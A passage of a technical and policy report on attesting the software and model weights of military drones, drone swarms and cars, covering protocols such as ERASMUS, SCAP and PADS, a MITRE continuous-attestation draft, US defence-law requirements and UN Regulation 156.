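Abstracts from the seL4 Summit (2026) describe further work on seL4 and INSPECTA. seL4's developers have extended its security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, the family that includes the chips in the CH-47F demonstration and RapidEdge. They are still working on a proof that programs cannot leak information through the timing of their actions. INSPECTA's tools can now generate monitors that check components and whole systems as they run. The INSPECTA team is also experimenting with AI agents that write the system models, code and tests, and people review the work at set points.

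If AI agents write more of a drone's software, its developers will need better evidence of how each approved version was made. In *Lifecycle Attestation for a High Assurance, Model-Based Developer Workflow*, Petz proposes measuring the development process. The measurements cover requirements, system models, build tools, test results and the finished programs. A verifier could then detect, for example, that someone had replaced a compiler or altered a test result before release. The researchers have connected the method to INSPECTA's open demonstration platform, but their work on its security and speed is at an early stage.

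The "models" in Petz's list are engineering descriptions of a system, not neural networks. Extending the method to a learned planner would mean adding signed training claims like those Tan and colleagues propose.

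## Drones out of radio contact: self-measurement and swarm attestation

The drone in the CASE demonstration could check its ground station only while the radio link worked. Many military drones will have to fly where connections are jammed, intermittent or absent, according to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*. If a verifier's nonce never reaches such a drone, the drone has nothing to sign. When contact returns, a fresh answer describes only the drone's present state, so the check would miss malware that ran for ten minutes and then erased itself. The request may also arrive when the drone can't spare the processor, for example during landing.

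### Records the drone makes for itself

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, let the device decide when to measure. Protected code wakes at scheduled times, hashes the memory and stores a record:

record = time, hash of memory, authentication code for both

The authentication code is a short number that can be computed only with a secret key, which the protected code and the verifier share. At the next contact, the drone sends its stored records to the verifier, which compares each hash with the reference value.

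The records can sit in ordinary memory. Malware can delete or alter them there, but it cannot write a valid one without the key, and the verifier knows how many to expect, so a missing record is a sign of tampering. But ERASMUS requires a clock that software cannot set. Otherwise, malware could delete the record that exposed it, turn the clock back and leave the device, which would then make a clean record with the same timestamp.

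Measuring more often makes a brief infection more likely to be detected, while collecting the records more often lets the operator learn of it sooner. Suppose a drone measures itself every 60 seconds and hands over its records after a 40-minute flight. It needs space for 40 records, because new ones overwrite the oldest. A measurement might detect malware in the second minute, but the operator would learn of it 38 minutes later. ERASMUS does nothing to stop the malware during the flight.

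Storing data until contact returns already works for other kinds of records. In a Swedish Air Force demonstration, the AI company Scaleout cut the connection to a laboratory computer. The computer kept running its model at the full frame rate, logged its detections and sent the backlog when the connection returned, starting with the most urgent data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. Attestation records would add little to such a backlog.

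### Why the schedule has to be secret

If the drone takes one measurement a minute at times the malware cannot predict, a 15-second visit has a chance of about 15/60, or 25%, of coinciding with one. The chance of catching at least one of ten independent visits is much higher:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

If the drone instead took its measurements exactly on the minute, malware could leave one second before each measurement and return one second after. It would be active for 58 seconds of every minute, and every record would look healthy. The spot checks on cameras need random timing for the same reason.

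Carpent and colleagues propose generating the waiting times between measurements from the secret key, within a lower and an upper limit, and hiding the timer from all other software. Malware can still read the time of the last measurement in the records. With limits of 30 and 90 seconds, the drone measures itself about once a minute, but malware that arrives just after a measurement and leaves 15 seconds later is certain to go undetected. A lower limit close to zero removes that certainty.

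### The cost of measuring

In Carpent and colleagues' test on a 1 GHz board, measuring 10 MB of memory took 285.6 milliseconds, and handing over the stored result took 0.015 milliseconds. With attestation on request, the board would have had to do the whole measurement during the contact. On an 8 MHz microcontroller, measuring 10 KB took seven seconds. Self-measurement and attestation on request each required about 13% more registers and 14% more logic than the unmodified microcontroller had.

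ERASMUS changes when the measurement work is done but does not reduce it. With one measurement a minute, the 1 GHz board would spend less than 0.5% of its time measuring. However, each measurement would stop other work for just over a quarter of a second, in which a 30-frame-a-second camera delivers eight frames. A drone could postpone a measurement during a difficult manoeuvre, and Carpent and colleagues describe a version that allows this within a set window. But malware could then keep cancelling measurements and falsely report that the flight required it. The verifier would need other evidence, such as the flight log, to judge whether each delay was justified.

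The design also doesn't replace the nonce. Carpent and colleagues recommend a check on request when the operator needs a current answer, such as just before or after a software update. The operator also needs a current answer at take-off.

### Collecting results along a tree

An operator with 100 drones could send each one a separate attestation request, but some may be out of the ground station's range. In a swarm, the drones can pass requests and results to one another. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 protocols for attesting groups of devices.

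SCAP, which Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer (2017), in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, describe, gathers the results along a tree:

1. The operator sends a request with the current time to one drone within range.
2. Each drone passes the request to its neighbours. The drone that first delivers it to a neighbour becomes that neighbour's parent.
3. Protected code on each drone compares its software with the approved states listed in the request. A drone that fails the comparison leaves the round and starts a repair.
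4. Each healthy drone encrypts the time with its own key. It combines the result with those from the drones below it and sends the total to its parent.

The drones combine their results bit by bit, writing 1 where the number of ones is odd and 0 where it is even. If three drones produce 0110, 1010 and 0011, the total is 1111. The operator holds all three keys and can calculate the same total. Without the third drone, the total would be 1100. A list with one bit for each drone shows which drones the total includes.

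This keeps the report short, but the tree must stay connected until the last result arrives. If a drone flies out of its parent's range, the results from every drone below it are delayed or lost. Drones can't send results by two routes with this method, because a result that is added twice cancels itself out. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer therefore designed another way to combine results from moving devices, which fits reports from 4,000 devices into about 1 KB. ERASMUS would also help, because the tree would only have to stay connected long enough to pass on finished records. The drones could also take turns measuring themselves, so that most of the swarm is always free to work.

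### Consensus among moving drones

*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) attests a swarm without using a tree. All devices measure themselves at the same secret time and compare the result with reference values they already hold. Each then keeps a table with two bits for every member of the swarm: 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown. The devices broadcast their tables at regular intervals. A device that receives a table combines it with its own, keeping a 1 only where both tables have a 1.

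In a swarm of three drones, A and B are healthy and C is compromised:

| Event | A's table | B's table | C's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| After self-measurement | 10 11 11 | 11 10 11 | 11 11 00 |
| A and B meet | 10 10 11 | 10 10 11 | 11 11 00 |
| B and C meet | 10 10 11 | 10 10 00 | 10 10 00 |

The operator can now learn the state of the whole swarm from B alone. A lists C as unknown until it receives a newer table. Even the compromised drone reports accurately, because protected code takes the measurements and keeps the table, so malware in the ordinary software can't change the result.

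In a swarm of *n* devices, each message has 2*n* + 224 bits. A swarm of 100 needs 53 bytes, which fits into one 127-byte frame of the low-power radio standard that Ambrosin and colleagues simulated. A swarm of 8,196 needs about 2 KB, or at least 17 frames. In the simulation, the devices moved at random, had a radio range of 75 metres and broadcast twice a second. Even in the largest swarm, 95% of the devices had results for 95% of those within reach in less than 70 seconds on average. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.4 kilometres in that time, so the results the operator receives are slightly out of date.

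Experiments with real devices have been much smaller. *Swarm-Net* (2024), which uses a neural network to check samples of the devices' memory, collected its data from physical networks of four and six nodes.

### What a captured drone can forge

If a whole swarm shares a key, anyone who captures one drone and extracts the key can impersonate every drone in the swarm. Ahmadi and colleagues find this weakness in SIMPLE+, a protocol in which every device holds the same two keys. SANA avoids it by giving each device its own signing key.

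The main version of PADS also uses a shared key. A captor who had it could broadcast false tables that mark a healthy drone as compromised, or a drone of unknown status as healthy. They could not clear a drone already marked as compromised, because the rule for combining tables never changes a compromised entry back to healthy. Ambrosin and colleagues leave physical capture out of their threat model. They recommend separate keys to protect against it, but note that a small device can take a thousand times as long to compute a signature as a shared-key authentication code.

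SHOTS, a 2022 protocol for drone swarms, stores no keys. Each drone derives its secrets from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing variations. To measure itself, the drone reads its program memory in random order, and a central verifier judges the result. The SHOTS paper calls the protocol resistant to physical attack, but Ahmadi and colleagues point out that it assumes an attacker who can read the drone's memory but not change it. Someone who captures a drone may also be able to change its memory.

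Other designs leave out attacks on hardware altogether. The security definition in *ESAU* (October 2026), a swarm protocol, covers an attacker who can alter any device's software and any message, but not one who opens a device.

### Absence as a sign of capture

Several protocols try to detect capture by assuming that an attacker has to take a device offline to open it. In an early version, every device regularly sent a message, called a heartbeat, to every other device to show it was still online. The number of messages grew with the square of the swarm's size, and the whole network counted as compromised if one heartbeat was lost.

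In SCAP, one device acts as leader and issues a new secret in each period. A device can obtain the new secret from a neighbour only by proving that it knows the current one. A device that misses a period can't get any later secret, so it drops out of the swarm. The number of messages grows only in proportion to the swarm's size.

The period for which each secret is used must be no longer than half the time an attacker needs to open a device. Each device can hold the secrets for both the current period and the next, so an attacker who opened one in less than two periods could extract a secret that still works. If opening a drone takes at least two hours, the swarm needs a new secret at least every hour. SCAP can identify the compromised devices only while they are in the minority.

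Nobody can be sure how long an attack takes. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer estimate hours to weeks in a specialised laboratory, and *slimIoT* (2018) assumes that designers know the minimum in advance. But the voltage glitch on Tesla's computer took only about six seconds on average once the board was ready. An enemy who had practised on earlier wrecks could probably prepare the next board faster.

### Jamming makes honest drones look captured

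A jammed drone misses heartbeats just as a captured one does. If a jammer cuts off 20 drones in a swarm of 50 for longer than one period, and the enemy captures one of them, all 20 drop out under SCAP's rule, including the 19 that were not captured. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer accept that no protocol can prevent jamming, and argue that it doesn't weaken SCAP because it can't make a compromised network appear healthy. They are right about the verdict, but the jammer has still removed 40% of the swarm without breaking any cryptography.

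SCAP can recover if jamming splits a swarm into groups, because a group that loses its leader elects another. Sharifi and colleagues also think that backup links and relays through other drones are effective against jamming in fleets. Neither helps a drone that is completely cut off.

PADS lists an unreachable drone as unknown rather than compromised, and leaves the operator to decide whether silence counts as a failed check. A reasonable rule would be to readmit a drone after a fresh check if it was out of contact for less time than an attack takes. After a longer absence, someone should inspect it and give it new keys. Its ERASMUS records can't rule out tampering, because a captor with the key could have written them.

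Some drones could protect their data by erasing it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) lists deleting sensitive flight data as a possible emergency procedure. A drone could also erase the key to its encrypted model after a long time without radio contact, but then an enemy could disable the drone's detector by jamming its radio for long enough.

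### Captured drones in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 a Ukrainian electronics expert published photographs of a downed Russian Shahed-136 attack drone carrying an NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI module, according to *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025). *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Ukrainian investigators have since linked the module to four families of Russian weapons. The modules from the July 2026 attack on Zaporizhzhia and from test drones that survived intact were unencrypted.

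Swarm attestation stops being useful when drones don't transmit. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes a group of about six drones that flew without transmitting any radio signals and had no antennas for contact with an operator. Such a drone can't answer a nonce or send a heartbeat, and if it explodes on its target, nobody can collect its records, so the last useful check is the one before launch. Its model could still be encrypted, but the drone would have to carry the key, and a captor could try to extract the key from any drone that failed to explode.

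A US Navy underwater drone may have been better protected. Iran recovered the vehicle, a Dive-LD made by Anduril, after it malfunctioned near the Strait of Hormuz. In a September 2026 Reuters report, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, the defence analyst Bryan Clark expects that Iranian engineers can copy the mechanical parts but doubts that they can get into the software, which reportedly has defences against intrusion. The Navy said the vehicle was an older, defective model and carried no classified sonar or radar.

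All these cases concern whether a captor can read a drone's software. None of the reports describes a captured drone that rejoined its own side with an altered model or forged attestation results, so the evidence on how well self-measurement and swarm attestation work still comes from simulations and laboratories.

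## Continuous attestation and failed checks: the MITRE framework and US defence law

When a drone fails attestation or returns no result, its operator must decide what it should do next. When a server fails, operators usually withdraw its keys and replace its software. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) sets out checks and rules that would automate this response. Half of the contributors work at the research organisation MITRE and the rest at two security companies. The draft, which MITRE opened for public comment in May, covers software running in TEEs in the cloud, on edge devices and in tactical settings.

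### Three layers of evidence

The framework sorts evidence into three layers, and an operator can start with the first and add the others later.

| Layer | Question | Typical evidence | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with approved firmware? | Signed hardware report, boot measurements, minimum firmware version | Pass, fail |
| Image | Is the loaded software the approved software? | Hashes and signatures of software packages, record of programs loaded at start-up | Pass, fail |
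| Runtime | Has the software stayed intact since start-up? | Kernel tables and modules, programs started, network connections | Pass, alert, fail |

The device gathers runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default. An alert means a program has departed from its usual pattern. Operators can use alerts to correct that pattern before they start enforcing it. If any layer fails, the whole device fails. If the graphics processor has its own trusted execution environment (TEE), it must pass a separate check.

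The platform's maker sets the reference values for the kernel and the monitoring programs. Customers can't change these values, so an intruder who steals a customer's account can't approve an altered kernel.

The basic kernel checks are known to miss code that a privileged program attaches to kernel functions. Linux allows this, for example for debugging, and it changes none of the tables that the checks hash. Spina and colleagues recommend also listing the attached code, but they accept a device that doesn't, as long as its operator discloses the gap.

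### A verifier on the device

In the earlier examples, the verifier was usually a separate machine. Here it runs inside the TEE or right beside it, and only its signed verdict leaves the device. This keeps memory contents private and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel data over the network.

Short reports would suit a drone with a weak radio link, but the framework makes them longer by requiring signatures that can withstand a future quantum computer. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, the framework's example of a suitable standard, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. It would need at least 20 of the 127-byte radio frames used in the PADS simulation.

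Each report contains the verdict, a timestamp and a counter that rises by one with each report. If the last report the operator accepted was number 418, the operator will reject a replayed "pass" numbered 417. A reboot resets the counter, so the operator must then discard all trust established before the reboot and require a complete new check.

The draft treats a device that stops reporting as having failed its check. It recommends a limit of twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes by default. This stops an intruder from hiding a failed check by blocking reports, but two minutes of jamming would also make a healthy drone fail. The draft mentions message protocols suited to intermittent connections, but applies the same rule to all of them.

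The advice on industrial control systems is the most applicable to vehicles. Checks must not delay the control loop, and the interval between them should match the length of the control cycle. A flight controller that corrects the motors 250 times a second has a cycle of four milliseconds, which is far too short for a kernel check. A drone's designer would do better to base the interval on how far the drone can safely travel with a corrupted detector. At the default interval of 60 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres between checks.

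### Checking weights while decrypting them

Spina and colleagues treat a model's weights as data and verify them differently from programs. They note that weight files can exceed 100 GB, and that hashing them at start-up would take too long. Their alternative is authenticated encryption:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key, which also produces a short tag that depends on every byte.
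2. After the device has passed attestation, a key server sends it the key.
3. The device decrypts the weights and recalculates the tag as it goes.
4. If the tags differ, the device rejects the weights.

The time saved depends on the size of the file. At an assumed speed of 1 GB per second, a separate hash would take:

100 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 100 seconds

0.025 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 0.025 seconds

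The first figure is for a large language model and the second for a 25 MB detector. Authenticated encryption also has to process every byte, so it saves time only because the device combines the check with decryption it needs anyway. That could save more than a minute and a half at each start for the large model, but it saves less than the time between two camera frames for the detector. Even at the speed of the Raspberry Pi described earlier, hashing the detector would take about six seconds, which is acceptable before take-off.

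Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the hash on a small vehicle. Encryption is still worthwhile because it hides the weights from anyone who captures the drone without its key. But a valid authentication tag shows only that someone with the secret key encrypted the file, so a key stolen from one drone endangers every drone that shares it, as with the ASCON-protected sensors. A hash in a signed manifest prevents this because the drones hold only the developer's public key. The two methods therefore don't protect integrity equally, although Spina and colleagues call them equivalent.

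Like a signature, a tag does not by itself stop a device from accepting an old version, but the developer can include the version number in the data the tag covers so that the device can check it. AES-GCM, the cipher named in the draft, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, so a 100 GB model needs at least two messages, each with its own tag. The design must link the messages, or an intruder could combine parts of two releases.

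Using both methods is probably best for a drone's detector. Decrypting and then hashing 25 MB would take about 0.05 seconds at the assumed speed.

The framework also calls for a signature on the list of model files and a hash of the guardrail settings, such as a chatbot's content filters. A drone's nearest equivalents to guardrail settings are its list of labels and the confidence threshold for acting on a detection, and these should be hashed too. The framework does not cover poisoned training data, so a backdoor in the approved weights would pass its checks.

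### What stays unchecked after loading

Once the device has decrypted the weights, the tag no longer protects them. The runtime layer monitors the kernel, the programs and their connections, none of which change when a bit in a weight is flipped. The draft's list of residual risks includes attacks that alter only data. The draft allows for external tools that detect drift in a model's outputs, but does not yet define what evidence they should supply. To detect a flipped bit, a vehicle would need one of the memory checks described earlier, such as HASHTAG.

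Two other exclusions matter more for a drone than for a server. Spina and colleagues exclude physical attacks because they rely on the cloud provider's guards and locked doors to prevent them, and a drone in a field has neither. They also exclude attacks that only stop the software from running, though a drone that loses its detector may hit something. They exclude these because a TEE protects secrecy and integrity but cannot guarantee that a program gets processor time.

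### Withdrawing the keys

The framework's main response to a failed check is "state-gated I/O" (input and output). The key server releases the keys for the device's models and storage only while the device passes. If the device fails, the server revokes the keys, so the software can no longer do useful work. Spina and colleagues recommend reinstalling everything instead of repairing the failed system, and requiring the replacement to pass a full check. For fleets, they recommend automatic recovery, with human involvement depending on how serious the failure is.

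This works well before take-off, since a drone that never receives the key cannot load the model. Once in the air, the drone has already decrypted the weights, so revoking the key on a server doesn't remove them from its memory. Erasing them after a loss of contact would bring back the jamming problem described earlier.

Withdrawing a drone's identity is safer. The draft suggests credentials that last no more than two or three times the checking interval. After a drone fails a check and its credential expires, the ground station and the other drones can ignore its reports, but the drone can still fly home.

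### Choosing a response for a moving vehicle

Spina and colleagues do not discuss fallback controllers or safe stopping, so a vehicle's designer has to look elsewhere for these. The main options protect against different things:

| Response | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | Keeps altered software out of use | A wrong reference value grounds healthy vehicles |
| Withdraw keys | Blocks new models and access to shared services | Weights already in memory keep working |
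| Reload a clean copy | Restores the approved weights | Altered software may control the reload |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Takes control away from the suspect model | The controller may share the same fault |
| Land or stop | Ends the journey | The nearest place may be dangerous |

If a check fails while the vehicle is parked, it should usually refuse to start, because a delay does little harm. If the vehicle is moving, it should first stop acting on the suspect model's output. If only the weights are wrong, the same computer can then reload them or run a simpler program. If the firmware or kernel has failed, nothing on that computer can be trusted, including its backup, and a separate processor has to take control.

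Aviation engineers call the switch to a simpler controller run-time assurance. ASTM International describes the method in its standard F3269. A monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with fixed safety limits. When the aircraft is about to cross one, a switch hands control to a recovery function simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. The controller it replaces can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. In 2020 a group including Darren Cofer, whose team later built the CASE drone, applied the standard to a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. In their demonstration, the aircraft stayed safe even when the network had defects.

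The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres a second, takes half a second to switch controllers and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop, so the monitor must act at least 30 metres before a forbidden zone. An integrity check once a minute is too infrequent to protect that boundary, but the operator can use it to detect tampering that has not yet caused dangerous behaviour and to decide whether to trust the model again after a recovery.

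The recovery function needs its own trustworthy inputs. If it uses the same altered detector to find a landing place, switching controllers achieves little. A basic controller that holds height with a barometer and an inertial sensor has less information about the surroundings but does not depend on the detector.

Cars have a comparable procedure, the minimal-risk manoeuvre. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to slow down no earlier than ten seconds after the prompt, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car at 100 km/h travels up to 278 metres during a ten-second wait, then needs about 96 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared. The regulation lets the car begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, so the manufacturer has to decide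 whether altered weights count as one. They probably should count if the car has no other way to detect the road. If a second, independent system can still keep the car in its lane, a short wait for the driver may be safer than stopping on a motorway.

### False alarms and missed tampering

A fleet of 500 drones, each flying two hours a day and checking itself once a minute, makes 60,000 checks a day. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the fleet has about 219 false alarms a year. If tampering happens once a year and the check always finds it, only one alarm in 220 is genuine. Landing immediately after every alarm then makes sense only if the tampered drone would do more harm than 220 forced landings.

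For a camera drone over a city, it might not. An armed drone could do much more harm, but it can disable its weapon and fly home, which is less disruptive than landing. In general, the first response to an alarm should disrupt little if the alarm is false. The drone can ignore its detector, slow down and repeat the check, then land if the second check also fails.

Repeating the check removes most alarms caused by random errors, but it does not help if the verifier has an outdated reference value, because the same healthy software will fail every time. If an operator updates 500 drones but forgets to update the list of approved hashes, all of them could fail at once, and an automatic landing rule would bring down every drone in the air. An attacker who could alter the list could cause the same failure. Spina and colleagues recommend including a hash of the verifier's own settings in the evidence,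 mainly to expose a verifier that someone has made too lenient, but the hash would also expose one that wrongly rejects approved software.

The US Air Force's F-16 has a system that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its designers faced a similar trade-off, and they put doing no harm first, not hindering the pilot second and avoiding the crash third. They accepted that the system would miss some crashes, because pilots would switch off one that interfered too often. Operators would probably also switch off an integrity check that kept landing healthy drones.

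### What sections 1512 and 1513 require

The US Congress has told the Pentagon to protect its AI from tampering, but has not specified how vehicles should prove their state or respond to a failed check. The defence authorisation act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems and models. The policy must cover "model tampering", supply-chain attacks and other threats throughout a system's life. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring systems to protect them from corruption and unauthorised manipulation.

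The same section requires a review of the department's current practice, and a report that identifies gaps and analyses whether commercial products that protect AI at runtime could help. Continuous attestation would fit that description, although Congress did not name it.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) applies to AI that the Pentagon buys. Its definition of covered technology includes source code, weights, training data and the software used to evaluate the system, so a detector on a purchased drone appears to be covered. The Pentagon must write a security framework that addresses adversarial tampering, counterfeit parts, poisoned data and continuous monitoring, then put the resulting requirements into its contracts.

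Congress wants security to be proportionate to the danger from theft or tampering, but it also tells the Pentagon to prioritize the most capable AI systems. A small detector is less capable than a large language model, but it may help aim a weapon. The Pentagon will have to decide how much that use raises the detector's priority.

It must also weigh security against delays to AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the department will give security enough weight, because Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in his January strategy memo that "speed wins". An analysis in Lawfare is more hopeful because Hegseth also counts secure use as part of responsible AI. Both may be right, since a department can value security and still reject a check that delays a weapon.

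### What the Pentagon has delivered

| Task | Section | Due | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department-wide security policy | 1512 | 16 June 2026 | None found |
| Progress update on the framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 | None found |
| Report on the security review | 1512 | 31 August 2026 | None found |
| Security framework | 1513 | No deadline | None found |

No public documents show that the Pentagon met the deadlines, but the law does not require it to publish the update or the report, and it may have given them to the committees privately. Three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still owed.

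The framework could take much longer. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) compares it with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's security certification for contractors. CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and took effect only in late 2025. The comparison fits because Congress wants the AI framework to extend existing programmes, including CMMC, and the Pentagon has since suspended part of CMMC.

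Contractors began assessing themselves under CMMC in November 2025, according to the schedule in MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. A second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required outside audits for many contracts. The Pentagon suspended it on 13 July after suppliers complained about the cost and long waits, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing in November of a quote of almost $200,000 for preparation, an audit and any repairs. Self-assessments and the underlying security duties remain in force. The reform task force outlined its next steps in late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the second phase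 was still on hold in mid-November.

The suspension removes an outside check on the companies that build and store military models, but it doesn't change what runs on a drone. The certification covers how contractors protect sensitive information on their systems, so a company could pass every audit and still sell a drone that never verifies its model's weights.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants a more dynamic CMMC programme that relies less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The MITRE draft offers one way to do this. A device that passes attestation could issue signed, short-lived statements that it meets specific technical requirements, including some from CMMC, and a failed check would cancel them all. Spina and colleagues limit the idea to requirements that a machine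 can verify, so a person would still have to check things like staff training. The approach could reduce audit work, though small suppliers would first have to pay for the attestation system.

MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the Pentagon's model contract clauses on the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models. A contractor has 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output, which is too slow for a moving vehicle that needs a response within seconds. The clauses also do not cover altered weights.

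A House subcommittee's proposals for the next defence act address the problem more directly. The May 2026 text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would add at least three weapon platforms to a trial of near-real-time monitoring and create a programme for reporting AI incidents. It would also require rules for testing autonomous weapons and revalidating them quickly. These rules would matter after a failed check, because a drone with a corrected model needs a new approval before it flies again.

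## Cars: the software state fixed by UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 has applied to carmakers since January 2021, while the Pentagon is still working out its rules for military AI. The regulation ties a car's legal approval to identified software and governs how manufacturers change that software after selling the car. In April 2026, the page *UN Regulation No. 156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, listed 61 contracting parties.

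### Type approval and the software number

Under type approval, an authority examines a sample vehicle and its documents before the manufacturer can sell the model. Every car of that type must then match the approved vehicle. Separate UN regulations cover steering, braking and other systems. A software update can change thousands of cars overnight, so that they no longer match the approved vehicle.

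The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) requires an authority to assess the manufacturer as well as the car. The manufacturer must show that it has a sound system for managing software updates, for which it receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority also tests a vehicle to confirm that the documented measures exist.

The RXSWIN, a software identification number that the manufacturer defines, links a car's approval to its software. The X stands for the number of another regulation, so the software relevant to steering, under Regulation 79, has an R79SWIN. One number can cover programs on several of the car's computers. A car can also have several numbers, because each regulation has its own, as Zastrow (2021) explained in a talk for the carmaker Stellantis.

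An RXSWIN is only a label. "Integrity validation data" represents the software's contents and can be compared with the software to detect errors or changes. In attestation, such data is called a reference value. The definition allows hashes but also weaker checksums.

The manufacturer's main duties are:

| Duty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Record | Hardware, software and settings of approved systems before and after each update |
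| Record | A register of all software behind each RXSWIN, with versions and integrity validation data |
| Record | The cars due to receive the update, its purpose, its effects and confirmation that it passed its tests |
| Protect | The update itself, the delivery process, and the numbers or versions stored on the car |
| Make readable | The RXSWIN, at least through the diagnostic port that workshops use |

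In the original version of the regulation, a manufacturer that doesn't store RXSWINs on the car can declare its software versions to the authority instead. The car must then make those versions readable through the port.

### Updates over the air

The regulation requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of every update well enough to "reasonably prevent" tampering, but it doesn't prescribe a signature method. It also sets conditions on how cars install wireless updates.

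The car must have enough power to finish the update and, if necessary, to recover from a failure. Suppose a computer draws 100 watts, installation takes 20 minutes and restoring the old version would take another 20:

100 watts × 40 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 67 watt-hours

The car should not start the installation with less than that available, in addition to whatever its other systems need.

If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which the regulation defines as a mode without unreasonable risk. A parked car could reach a safe state by leaving lane-keeping off, while a moving car may need a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Restoring an old version can conflict with a ban on outdated releases. A manufacturer can avoid this conflict by having the car reject the old version only after the new one has started correctly.

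If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the car during installation. It must also be able to tell the user beforehand what will change and how long the update will take, and afterwards whether it worked. Updates that need a skilled step, such as recalibrating a sensor, can proceed only if a qualified person is present or controls the process.

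### A lane-keeping network with new weights

Suppose a manufacturer retrains the network that keeps a car in its lane. The program, the layers and the file size stay the same, and only the weights change. The new network follows faded road markings better but steers slightly later in bends.

The manufacturer must first assess whether the update alters an approved system, whether the old test results still describe the car and whether other systems depend on the change. Here the steering has changed, so the old results may no longer apply. The manufacturer must also check that the update suits each target car's last known configuration. Cars with a different camera or processor may need a separately compiled and tested file.

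The manufacturer then takes the change to the authority that approved the steering, which can accept the documents or ask for more tests. If the manufacturer had concluded that the update didn't affect any approval, it could have recorded its reasons and gone ahead. That judgement is harder for a neural network than for most programs, because new weights can change the network's behaviour in situations that no test covered.

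The regulation requires a new RXSWIN only if the change leads to an extended or new approval. The register might look like this after two rounds of retraining:

| Release | Weights version | Hash begins | Steering approval | R79SWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 3.0 | 7c1e | First approval | LK-07 |
| First retraining | 3.1 | b402 | Extended | LK-08 |
| Second retraining | 3.2 | 19fa | No change needed | LK-08 |

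A car that reports LK-08 could legitimately have either of two sets of weights. If the same network also handles emergency lane-keeping, the manufacturer has to assess the emergency lane-keeping approval separately. Regulation 178, which covers those systems, took effect on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory Changes*.

The manufacturer then signs the file and sends it to the target cars. Each car verifies the signature, waits until it is parked with enough power, installs the weights and stores the new number.

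Two years later, an inspector plugs a reader into the diagnostic port and sees LK-08, the expected number. But suppose the owner has meanwhile installed weights from a tuning company and left the number alone. The car still passes. Stronger checks are possible:

| What the car returns | What the inspector learns | How altered weights could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stored RXSWIN | Which approved software should be installed | The number stays the same |
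| Hash computed on request | What the weights file contains | An altered program returns the expected hash |
| Signed attestation with a nonce | What protected hardware measured | Someone has stolen the key, or changed the weights after the measurement |

The regulation already provides for part of a stronger check. Manufacturers must be able to give authorities the register, including its integrity validation data, for recalls and periodic inspections. They must also have a way to verify that the versions on a car's components match its RXSWIN. Inspectors could therefore obtain the approved hash. The original version doesn't require the car to measure its installed weights and sign the result. A manufacturer could add this voluntarily, though the theft of Tesla's board key shows that the signing key would need strong protection.

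### Weights count as software, but the text doesn't name them

On a plain reading of the original version of Regulation 156, replacing only a model's weights is a software update, although the regulation does not mention weights. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system made up of "digital data and instruction", and weights are digital data. Its definition of an update also includes a change to configuration parameters.

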